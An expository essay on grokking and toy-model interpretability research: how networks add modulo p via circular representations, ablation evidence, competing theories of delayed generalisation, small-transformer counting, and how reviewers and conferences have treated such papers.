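where $n$ depends on the size of the layer. With $n = 100$, all of them lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and round to 0. Some weights grow later in training, at about the time accuracy on unseen examples improves, and a few of these happen to round to primes. In the double descent experiment, the larger networks also have more weights to count. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that replacing primes with the size of the weights would remove the absurdity, but might still not give an explanation of much use elsewhere.

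The mock theory is a good warning against explanations that rest on two curves rising together. It applies less to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers intervene on the network. In many simple networks, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out changes the number of primes but not the answers, so the primes can't be what produces the answers. An account of modular addition that survives ablation has passed a test that the prime theory would fail. The main objection, that the account may be too narrow, still remains.

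### The three objections they answer

Jeffares and van der Schaar first consider the reply that some research needs no practical purpose because curiosity is reason enough. They accept this for parts of mathematics and philosophy, but argue that most deep learning researchers want their work to be useful eventually. They cite Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues' survey of highly cited papers, in which 96% of the papers appealed to performance and more than half to real-world application. A reviewer who values understanding for its own sake can accept these figures and keep that view, because evidence of what the field rewards doesn't establish that the field is right to reward it.

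Others might say that researchers already know this and study grokking for its wider implications. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that many papers explain a single phenomenon without connecting it to anything broader, though they admit this judgement is subjective.

The last objection is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will prove useful. The reply is that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that researchers and funding bodies make such estimates all the time. That is reasonable for someone choosing a project, but less reassuring when a reviewer rejects a finished paper, because the 2014 NeurIPS experiment found no meaningful correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their later citations. Potts recalls that researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end, and that number theory seemed irrelevant before modern encryption. However,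 his examples are all successes and leave out the subjects that stayed obscure.

### Pope's earlier criticism

Quintin Pope, who writes about AI alignment, criticised grokking research in 2023 after reading several of its best-known papers. He had once hoped that grokking would be a minimal example of how neural networks generalise, but came to think it was an unimportant side effect of mediocre training settings. In his account, these settings lead the network to memorise its examples first, but include some pressure, such as weight decay, that eventually makes it generalise. Better settings can remove the delay before it generalises. Pearce and colleagues' thirty-digit networks fit this account, since more weight decay made them learn the rule straight away.

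Pope concluded that anyone training a useful system should want it to generalise immediately, and that a powerful AI system would presumably have good training settings, so he saw little reason to expect lessons from grokking to transfer. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote Pope's concern that such simplified domains will produce biased results.

He also thought that grokking experiments make the wrong comparison, between memorisation, which doesn't help with new examples, and a rule that handles all of them. In practice, several rules usually fit the training data but give different answers on new cases, and people want to know which one a network will learn. He therefore liked a study in which small transformers learned sentence structure from artificial data. He didn't object to small networks or synthetic tasks in themselves. He praised the reverse-engineering of modular addition as interpretability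 work, though he doubted that grokking was the best place to study sudden changes in training. A reviewer who shares his view of grokking could still accept a paper that explains how a network adds.

### What small models are good for

Toy models are useful for catching bad interpretability methods early, even if grokking is rare and no chatbot adds numbers by representing them on a circle. Interpretability methods can produce wrong results, which would be hard to notice on a chatbot. On a small network that adds numbers, researchers can compare a method's output with an algorithm they have already established. If the method gets that algorithm wrong, they have good reason to distrust it on larger networks. Success is weaker evidence, because the method might still fail on something more complicated. Failure isn't always decisive either, since some methods look for statistical patterns across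 thousands of features and a tiny network may have too few.

Being able to train many copies is valuable for a similar reason. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained hundreds of small models on two synthetic tasks, one with brackets and one that turned sentences into questions. Because the researchers knew which rules a model might follow on unfamiliar examples, they could look across all the models for links between internal structure and later behaviour. The paper warns that the same analysis may be difficult on larger models, and that useful structure is harder to identify when nobody knows the possible rules beforehand.

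Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves argue that small models also let more people take part. Experiments on grokking or double descent need little computing power and mostly textbook knowledge, while much other research depends on large budgets and tricks that insiders know. The settings are simple enough for mathematical theory, and researchers feel less pressure to beat a record, so a negative result can be interesting. These advantages don't make a particular paper good, but a reviewer who routinely asks for experiments on large language models is partly selecting authors by budget, which is close to what NeurIPS warns its area chairs about.

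The hardest evidence for defenders of toy models to answer comes from researchers who used to study them. Nanda, who led the modular addition study, now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, he has become more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024. His team now leaves toy models off its list of settings where open-ended exploration is likely to be productive. It thinks toy models are so far from the most advanced models that researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team still expects some great projects on toy models, but wants them to have a more convincing purpose and a better test of success.

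This is a serious judgement from people who know the work well, but it follows from their goals. The team wants to make very capable AI systems safe and prefers research that pays off within about ten years. A general machine learning conference has broader aims. The team also believes that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research, though its members disagree about how much. Its advice is about what researchers should work on next, not whether a finished study deserves publication.

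### How far the comparison with fruit flies goes

Defenders of toy models often draw an analogy to biology, as Pearce and colleagues did when they compared small networks to fruit flies. Biologists use flies, mice and other convenient species, known as model organisms, to study processes that are hard to examine in people. Gregor Mendel worked out basic rules of heredity by crossing pea plants and counting their traits, and his work is respected even though peas are simpler than people. The comparison is a fair argument for starting with something small enough to understand.

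The analogy between toy models and lab mice is a weak reason to expect toy results to carry over to larger models. Mice and people inherited many of their genes from common ancestors, so biologists have grounds to expect similar mechanisms in both, and more so in closely related species. Even so, many treatments that work in mice fail in people, which is why drugs go through human trials. A network that adds and a chatbot have no common ancestor, and although they may share a basic design and training procedure, they learned from completely different data. Trott writes that interpretability still needs a "phylogeny", a family tree of models that would predict which ones share which mechanisms.

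A fly also has to find food, avoid predators and mate with the same small brain. The addition network has only one task, so its circuit never has to share neurons with another. Researchers also create the toy network and choose its task. Biologists favour species that are easy to keep, but they can't design one to have an explainable brain.

Machine learning researchers can study models of many sizes between small and large, an advantage they have over biologists. Trott compared language models from the Pythia family with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using nine training runs of each. He looked for attention heads (the parts of a transformer that draw on earlier tokens) that attended mainly to the immediately preceding token. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about a thousand training steps, but their position in the network varied a good deal. A claim about when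 such heads form would therefore have carried over from the smallest model to the largest better than a claim about where they form. This evidence is limited because the models are closely related and were trained on the same text, and because Trott measured only what the heads attended to, not what they contributed to the output. Still, a comparison across model sizes supports extending a result to larger models much better than an analogy with flies does.

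### A test for reviewers

A reviewer can handle most of these doubts by asking whether the paper makes claims about systems other than the one it studied. If it does, it needs evidence from those systems. If it doesn't, the lack of large experiments isn't a flaw in the evidence. The reviewer may still find the result unimportant, but that judgement belongs under significance.

The claim that researchers can fully reverse-engineer a small network trained on modular addition is about that network and perhaps others trained in the same way. A reviewer should ask whether the explanation predicts the output for every pair of numbers, including any the network gets wrong, whether ablations have the expected effects, and whether retrained copies use the same algorithm. An experiment on a chatbot would not answer any of these questions. The reviewer should check the word "fully" with particular care,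 because it is wrong if the explanation leaves part of the network's output unaccounted for.

The same paper might conclude that neural networks can be reverse-engineered. Its small network proves that at least one can be. If the conclusion is meant to cover networks in general, including chatbots, the scaling objection is justified, and the authors should narrow the claim.

Modular addition experiments alone cannot establish that language models learn by grokking. That claim needs evidence from language models, and the definition of grokking has to change to fit them. Developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once, so there is no long period in which the model keeps seeing examples it has already fitted. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, adapted the definition and examined ten saved stages in the training of OLMoE, an open language model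 with 7 billion weights. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. Performance on related test questions often improved only later, after delays that varied between groups of texts. They call this local grokking, and state that the familiar form, in which a model memorises most of its data at once and later improves across the board, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

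Their evidence supports the claim that some abilities in one language model improve after its loss on related text has settled. Some of the sharpness of that improvement may come from grouping the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, since accuracy on such a group is bound to rise around that point. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also had to devise a new framework to report delayed learning of five grammatical patterns, and the word "analogue" in their title is appropriately cautious. Neither study shows that language models learn mainly this way.

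*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea of grokking from small algorithmic tasks to language models, arguing that as good text runs out, much longer training might produce understanding without new data. A reviewer of a paper built on that idea should ask for a language model trained many times over on a fixed body of text, and for a plot showing that it gets better on new text long after it has stopped improving on the old.

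## Grokking and modular addition papers in review

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. According to Communications of the ACM, they left a network training for much longer than intended and found that it had become almost perfect on examples it had never seen. They took the name from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Papers on grokking have since gone to workshops, the main conferences and TMLR. The public records of these papers contain much more about decisions than about what reviewers wrote.

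### The workshop paper that named grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights to fill in the blanks of a table. Each table listed the results of one operation on two symbols, such as addition modulo 97, division modulo 97, or one rearrangement of five objects followed by another. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, with no indication that 8 comes after 7. In the best-known run, on division with half the table for training, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest of the table.

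The length of the delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For the rearrangements, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on training examples and new ones rose at about the same time. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. The network failed to generalise on some operations. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, it only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the table. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of an addition network and saw the numbers arranged in a circle, but they didn't work out how the network used the circle.

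Their claims were modest. They offered the tables as a convenient place to test theories of generalisation, since anyone can repeat the experiments on a single graphics card, and didn't claim that large models grok. They did say they were looking for effects that don't depend on the type of network, and later work supports them on that point. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, published in TMLR, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that doesn't use neural networks.

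Power and colleagues first presented their work at a workshop on mathematical reasoning at ICLR 2021. The Math-AI workshop's *Accepted Papers* lists it as number 20. The Math-AI workshop's *Call for Papers* (2021) limited submissions to four pages, scheduled decisions four weeks after the deadline, and let authors publish the same work elsewhere. It also invited papers on designing good synthetic datasets, so an artificial task suited the theme. Authors submitted through CMT, conference software that doesn't make reviews public, so the acceptance is the only public evidence of what the reviewers thought.

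A longer version appeared as a preprint in January 2022. No version seems to have appeared in the proceedings of a main conference, and there is no public record of whether the researchers ever submitted one. The paper that started this line of research has therefore probably never had a full conference review.

### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network uses the circle for. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted those pairs but became accurate on the others only after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data.

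The network starts by turning each number into a position on a circle. For a number $a$ and a modulus $p$, the position has the coordinates

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right).$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency, the number of times the position goes round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to $p$. Each coordinate is a wave when plotted against $a$. The network uses several frequencies at once, so it represents each number by its values on several waves.

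To add $a$ and $b$, it has to turn the position of $a$ through the angle of $b$. Two identities from school trigonometry do this using only products of the coordinates it already has. Writing $w$ for $2\pi k/p$,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The network then compares the new position with the position of every possible answer $c$. A third identity gives the comparison:

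$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This is largest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer. The final score for $c$ is the sum of these terms over the frequencies in use,

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

although the trained network gives some frequencies more weight than others. Its answer is the $c$ with the highest score.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, because the ordinary sum, 9, is 2 more than 7. With $k = 1$, the number 5 sits at (−0.223, −0.975) on the circle and the number 4 at (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, which are the coordinates of the number 2. The network reaches this point without calculating 9 and subtracting 7, because adding 7 is a full turn around the circle and leads back to the same point.

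| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer scores 1, only slightly more than its neighbours, 1 and 3, which each score 0.62. The answers with the next-highest scores are 5 and 6 with $k = 2$, and 0 and 4 with $k = 3$. When the network adds the scores from all three frequencies, the right answer has a total of 3 and every other answer has a total of −0.5.

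The extra waves matter more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, so a small error anywhere in the network could raise one of them above the right answer. There are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Testing the explanation by ablation

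A network with periodic components could still add in some other way, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the products and sums that the identities require. They found signals inside the network that closely matched $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores for all 113 possible answers to each of the 12,769 input pairs.

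The researchers then tested the frequencies by removing them. Removing any one of the five from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%, so whatever the network was doing with the other frequencies was slightly hurting its performance. The researchers also deleted only the ten directions in the hidden layer's signals that carry the five frequencies, a sine and a cosine for each. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing at random among the 113 answers.

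For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a simple formula using waves of a single frequency closely approximated the neuron's output. When Nanda and colleagues also tested replacing all 433 outputs with these formulas, the loss rose by 3% from an already tiny value, and accuracy didn't change.

These tests are demanding, but the paper's claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered the network is slightly overstated. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and Nanda later acknowledged that some details of the model remained unexplained. The deletions show that the unexplained part contributes little to the right answers. That supports the algorithm as an explanation of how the network succeeds, which is what the paper needed, but it doesn't explain everything in the weights.

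### Measuring progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to track how the circuit formed during training. Their two measures were each a version of one of the ablations.

Restricted loss is the loss when the network may use only the five frequencies. It falls as the adding circuit improves, even if memorised answers still dominate the network's output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the five frequencies. Because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, removing five barely affects a network that has memorised its examples but greatly increases the loss of one that adds. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on adding, even for examples it had already memorised.

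| Passes through the data | Phase | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss and excluded loss fall; the five frequencies play no part yet |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall; training and test loss stay flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Test loss suddenly drops, and so does the size of the weights |

Accuracy stays flat during the second phase, even though the network is building the circuit the whole time. Accuracy jumps in the third phase, when weight decay removes the memorised answers, much as in Pearce and colleagues' thirty-digit task.

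The obvious weakness of both measures is that researchers can calculate them only in retrospect, once they know which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues conceded that they couldn't predict when the jump would come. They also wrote that the analysis had taken a great deal of manual effort, that the measures were specific to small networks on one task, and that larger models would need automated methods. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measure most completely, which also means that nobody has done as well on a harder problem.

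### What ICLR decided and what Nanda thought of it later

The work first appeared in August 2022 as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), a long post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The conference version has three more authors and a different emphasis. It opens with the abilities that large language models seem to acquire suddenly, and presents the addition network as a case study in finding steady progress beneath such jumps. According to the paper's contribution statement, Jacob Steinhardt suggested this framing. It gave reviewers a reason to care about the result even if they had no interest in modular addition.

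According to Nanda, the preprint server arXiv twice rejected the paper he wrote with colleagues. Its moderators check whether a submission is suitable for the site but don't referee it, so the rejections are weak evidence of how experts judged the science. ICLR then accepted the paper for its 2023 main track, and the conference programme lists it as an oral presentation in the top 25% tier. The programme gives no reasons, and Nanda's later account doesn't repeat what the reviewers wrote, so neither shows whether anyone raised the scaling objection or, if so, how the authors replied.

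That account is a frank review of his own post, which he added during an annual review of posts from 2022. Submitting to ICLR was his first serious experience of peer review. He found meeting academic conventions tedious and irritating, and was grateful that Lawrence Chan, the second author, did most of that work. He thought the process made "the writing, ideas and experiments" much better and clearer, but credited this largely to Chan's skill. It's therefore hard to say how much the reviewers contributed, since some of the improvement may have come from preparing the paper for them before they read it.

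Publication also made the work easier to cite and made it seem more respectable. But Nanda guessed that less than half of the paper's benefit to the field came from the conference, and thought its popularity on Twitter did much more to make people aware of it. He was unsure whether submitting it had been worth the effort.

One drawback was that some of the more interesting speculation ended up in Appendix E, including the idea that a network groks because the general solution is simpler than the memorised one. That idea turned out to be one of the most productive parts of the paper. A few months after the conference, a team developed it into a full theory and tested it. If reviewers or academic convention kept it out of the main text because the evidence was thin, that was defensible.

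Nanda is proud of the paper, mainly because it showed that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. Partly by luck, he had chosen a problem that people outside interpretability already cared about and that was unusually easy to analyse. He counted more than 100 citations in under a year, but noticed that many papers cited it only to show that the field exists. He gave more weight to the papers that wouldn't have existed without it.

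He also thinks people overrate the paper. His techniques are specific to modular addition and of little use on real models, though he hoped the algorithm might help explain how language models add. He considers grokking fragile because it appears only when the settings are just right and the network sees the same data repeatedly. People also underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. He called further work on algorithmic tasks "largely played out" and saw little value in showing again that networks trained on them can be interpreted.

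ICLR's decision can still be defended, because the first convincing demonstration that a method can work is worth more than the tenth, and the paper was explicit about its limits. Nanda's remarks suggest that reviewers should expect more from the tenth paper, and that those who knew his paper could reasonably judge a similar study less generously.

### Competing explanations of the delay

The addition algorithm describes what the network learns but doesn't explain why learning takes so long. Power and colleagues had found that weight decay helped their networks generalise, yet their run with the million-step delay used none. Nanda and colleagues found that their own networks never grokked modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

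In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues reported a disturbance late in training with adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. The disturbance could push a network towards a general solution even without weight decay. They presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on efficient training.

In a paper in the NeurIPS 2022 main proceedings, Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed a theory of grokking based on how the network arranges its numbers. They studied a simple model that converts each number into a list of adjustable values, adds the two lists, and passes the total to a second network that outputs the answer. Suppose the model has seen 1 + 4 but not 2 + 3. If it has spaced the numbers evenly, the two totals are identical, so it also gets 2 + 3 right. If the numbers are scattered at random, the totals differ and the model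 can only memorise. In this theory, the delay before generalisation is the time the model takes to arrange the numbers properly. The researchers used the theory to map which settings would lead to immediate generalisation, grokking, pure memorisation or failure to learn anything.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, in *Omnigrok*, shifted attention to the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, the loss on training examples looks like an L, high for small weights and then low and flat. The loss on unseen examples looks like a U, low only in the middle. A network that starts with very large weights quickly reaches the flat part of the L, where the training examples barely change the weights any further. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until they reach the bottom of the U, and accuracy on unseen examples jumps.

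*Omnigrok* used its theory to control grokking. Keeping the weights small eliminated it on arithmetic, and starting with unusually large weights induced it on images of handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, although the effect was weaker than on arithmetic. ICLR put *Omnigrok* and the paper by Nanda and colleagues in its top 25% tier in the same year.

The extension beyond arithmetic is a good answer to reviewers who complain about too few datasets or a limited domain, but it does little to address the scaling objection. The networks were still small, and the effect depended on abnormal starting weights, so Jeffares and van der Schaar could still call grokking an edge case.

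*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., September 2023) presented the theory that grew out of Appendix E. It describes a competition between a circuit that memorises and a circuit that generalises. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that can produce the same confident answers with smaller weights. The network groks if the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. It memorises first, then gradually shifts weight to the generalising circuit.

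Memorising 3,000 sums takes larger weights than memorising 1,000, while a circuit that can add needs weights of the same size however many sums it has to get right. There should therefore be a critical amount of data above which generalising takes smaller weights than memorising.

Varma and colleagues predicted two new effects from the critical amount of data and then produced both. In the first, which they called ungrokking, they kept training a grokked network on far less data, and it went back to memorising and its accuracy on unseen examples collapsed. In the second, semi-grokking, some networks trained on close to the critical amount improved late but stopped at middling accuracy. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but ungrokking happened when the researchers had only removed examples. As the theory also predicted, the strength of the weight decay made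 no difference to how much the network forgot.

Predicting a new effect is better evidence for a theory than fitting a curve to a known one. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* predicted new effects, and Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, argued in the discussion of the paper that rival theories either made no prediction about them or predicted the opposite. He described the paper as an elaboration and confirmation of the idea in Nanda and colleagues' appendix. He also acknowledged that the team's quantitative predictions "fell pretty flat" and that he could only speculate about why large starting weights induce grokking on images.

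This theory seems to have appeared only as a preprint, and no conference decision on it is public. The team may never have submitted it. Shah wrote that they were moving on because the project had taken longer than expected and had been less useful for AI safety than they had hoped. Researchers at a company with other priorities may not have thought a conference paper was worth several more months, so the lack of a decision shouldn't count as evidence that reviewers disliked the work.

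Two other papers on related ideas appeared at different kinds of venue. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill and colleagues, 2023), presented at an ICLR 2023 workshop, examined networks learning a task like the thirty-digit one. It found that a small group of neurons grew rapidly and took over from a larger group that generalised badly. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024), a purely theoretical treatment of modular addition, was accepted to the ICML 2024 main track. It proves that early in training, while a network still behaves much like a fixed statistical method, it can't generalise on this task unless it is trained on a constant fraction of all possible examples. Later, once the network has learned its own features, a much smaller fraction is enough, provided its weights stay small.

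Mohamadi and colleagues used even simpler networks than Nanda and colleagues did, with one hidden layer and an activation function chosen partly to make the mathematics manageable. A proof's value depends on the theorem and the method of proof, so reviewers can judge it on something other than scale. Mohamadi and colleagues also pointed out that part of their technique applies to sums of more than two numbers and may be useful on its own.

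### Other operations and other algorithms

If the circle were the only way a small network could add, researchers could treat modular addition as settled. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that it isn't. They called the algorithm found by Nanda and colleagues the Clock, and discovered that networks with a slightly different design could learn another, the Pizza. Such a network also places numbers on circles, but takes the midpoint between the two positions instead of turning one by the angle of the other. For the horizontal coordinate,

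$$\frac{\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The second factor on the right depends on the sum, as it should, but the first depends on the difference between the two numbers, which has nothing to do with the answer. Modulo 7 with $k = 1$, the size of the first factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 5 + 1. The numbers 5 and 1 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre and carries a weak signal. The network has to make up for this with other frequencies.

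Both kinds of network give correct sums and have circles in their weights, so a researcher who stopped after finding the circles would have missed the difference between them. Since even two toy models trained on the same task can work differently, an explanation of one toy model may not apply to a chatbot.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda had asked a similar question about other operations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They trained small networks on several groups, such as the rearrangements of five objects. A group is a collection of objects with an operation that follows some of the same rules as addition. They proposed one algorithm for all the groups, with modular addition as a special case. Networks trained from different random starting points used the same type of algorithm but built it from different components, so the evidence that networks converge on one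 solution was mixed.

Later in 2023, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on permutations and gave a different explanation, in which the network sorts the permutations into related blocks called cosets. Power and colleagues had noticed the same blocks in a plot of their own network's weights. Experts have disagreed about the algorithm even in a model small enough to inspect completely, so reviewers shouldn't assume that a toy-model explanation is right just because the network is tiny.

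*The Clock and the Pizza* (NeurIPS 2023) and *A Toy Model of Universality* (ICML 2023) are usually cited as main-conference papers. Both did more than repeat the original analysis. *The Clock and the Pizza* found a second solution to a problem that seemed solved, and *A Toy Model of Universality* tested whether different networks learn the same thing.

TMLR can suit the more routine work of checking how far the original explanation extends, because authors there don't have to argue for significance. *Towards Empirical Interpretation Of Internal Circuits And Properties In Grokked Transformers*, an anonymous submission to the journal, reports over a thousand experiments on subtraction, multiplication and more complicated formulas. Multiplication networks used all the frequencies, whereas addition networks use a few. Reusing the number positions from an addition network helped a new network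 learn subtraction but hindered it on multiplication. For formulas that networks failed to generalise on, the researchers found no clear pattern of waves. The study makes the addition result look more like a special case, which is useful for other specialists to know even if it gets little wider attention.

Repeated training runs have also cast doubt on how reliably networks grok. Nanda and colleagues reported that their networks grokked consistently across five random starting points and several variations. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, objects that researchers usually report grokking from single training runs. He trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights many times on modular arithmetic and measured how often it grokked. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a network can grok reliably under well-chosen settings and rarely under others.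 A reviewer of a new grokking paper could fairly ask how often the network grokked, and providing that rate would take very little work.

### Why the accepted papers are a poor sample

The table lists what is known about where these papers went.

| Paper | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | ICLR 2021 workshop; preprint in 2022 |
| Liu and colleagues' theory of number positions | NeurIPS 2022 main track |
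| Thilak and colleagues | NeurIPS 2022 workshop |
| Nanda and colleagues | ICLR 2023 main track, top 25% tier |
| Liu and colleagues, *Omnigrok* | ICLR 2023 main track, top 25% tier |
| Merrill and colleagues | ICLR 2023 workshop |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Usually cited as ICML 2023 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Usually cited as NeurIPS 2023 |
| Varma and colleagues | Preprint; no conference decision known |
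| Miller and colleagues | TMLR |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | ICML 2024 main track |

These papers show that conferences can accept a study of a tiny network trained on sums, even in a high tier, but they aren't enough to estimate how often reviewers reject such work. People remember and cite papers partly because a conference accepted them, so a list of well-known papers will contain few rejections whatever the true rejection rate is. The six main-track papers in the table could have come from eight submissions or from sixty.

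The workshop papers don't help much either. An acceptance list doesn't show whether a paper was first rejected from a main track, was sent to a workshop because the work was unfinished, or later appeared in a fuller version under another title.

The table's most serious gap is that it contains no known rejections or withdrawals. For a fair estimate, someone could take every paper on grokking or modular arithmetic submitted to ICLR over several years, including withdrawn ones, and compare their acceptance rate with that of other papers from the same years. Reading the reviews of the rejected papers would show whether reviewers had objected to their small scale or had found them wrong, badly written or too similar to Nanda and colleagues' paper. ICLR's public archive makes this possible, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

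## Counting and other small synthetic tasks in review

Papers on modular addition could benefit from the interest in grokking. There is no comparable puzzle behind a study of how a network counts the As in a list, although language models have often miscounted. Such studies are closer to ordinary toy-model work, so their reception may be more typical. The evidence about their reception consists of decisions, the papers themselves and one long public critique, but not the reviewers' own words.

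### Two ways to count to three

In one counting task, a network must output how often the last token in a sequence occurs. For the sequence A B A C A, drawn from a vocabulary of A, B, C and D, the answer is 3. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention then mixes information from different positions, and a feed-forward layer processes each position separately.

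One method is to average. Suppose each token has a coordinate of its own, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and attention gives all five positions the same weight. The result is

$$(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0),$$

which lists each token's share of the sequence. The feed-forward layer still has to pick out the share that belongs to A. Transformers add the output of attention to the embedding of the token they are processing, which here gives (1.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). Four neurons can each subtract 1 from one coordinate and output zero if the result is negative. Only 0.6 is left, and multiplying it by the length of the sequence gives 3.

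Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that writing the same sequence twice doubles every count but leaves each token's share of the sequence unchanged. A network can therefore count by averaging only if all sequences are the same length or it gets the length some other way.

The other method is to compare. The last A gives a high attention score to tokens that match it and a low score to the rest. With a score of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise, each A receives the weight

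$$\frac{e^5}{3e^5 + 2} \approx 0.332,$$

or almost exactly one third. If the last position also carries a tag that no other position has, the tag comes out of attention multiplied by 0.332. The feed-forward layer then computes 1/0.332, which is 3.01, and the nearest whole number is the count.

Averaging can lose the counts when the embedding has fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1). The average of A B A C A is (0.4, 0.2), because the C cancels one of the As. The average of A B D B A is also (0.4, 0.2). Both sequences end in A, so the feed-forward layer receives the same input for both. The right answers are 3 and 2, so no feed-forward layer, however large, can get both right.

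Other placements avoid exact ties, but the directions still overlap. Interpretability researchers call this superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary is at least twice the size of the embedding, the averaging method's error on some sequences grows at least in proportion to the square root of the sequence length. Comparing needs far fewer dimensions, but in a long sequence the network has to distinguish values as close as 1/99 and 1/100, and a feed-forward layer that outputs the count as a number needs more neurons as sequences get longer.

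### What the counting papers found

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, trained small transformers to report how often each token in a sequence occurs, using sequences of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. They call averaging "inventory-based" counting, which takes one hidden neuron per token in the vocabulary, and comparing "relation-based" counting, which can work with only one. The single-neuron result doesn't contradict Yehudai and colleagues, because a network that only has to choose from a short list of possible counts doesn't have to calculate 1/z.

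Small changes in design affected which method a network could use and how well it counted. The final version of the paper, by Behrens and colleagues, reports that networks with small embeddings performed better with softmax attention and a special token at the start of the sequence. In the comparing method, such a token can help because averaging the matches alone loses the count. Three matching As with a weight of one third each average to a plain A, and so do thirty As with a weight of one thirtieth each. If the start token gets the same score as a match, its weight is one quarter when there are three As and one thirty-first when there are thirty, so it preserves the count as the tag did in the example.

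Yehudai and colleagues rely more on proofs. Besides counting one chosen token, they study the harder task of finding the count of the most frequent token. To show that this is hard, they imagine two people who each hold a set of items and write their lists one after the other. The highest count is 2 if the sets share an item and 1 if they don't, so a network that solves the task can also tell whether the sets overlap, which is known to require a lot of communication between the two people. In a one-layer transformer, all information about the first list has to pass through attention, so the product of the number of dimensions, the number of attention heads and the bits of precision must grow with the vocabulary size or the sequence length, whichever is smaller. A larger feed-forward layer doesn't help. The result is weaker for deeper networks. If the vocabulary is larger than the embedding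 dimension, some tokens lie close together, and the network needs large weights to separate them.

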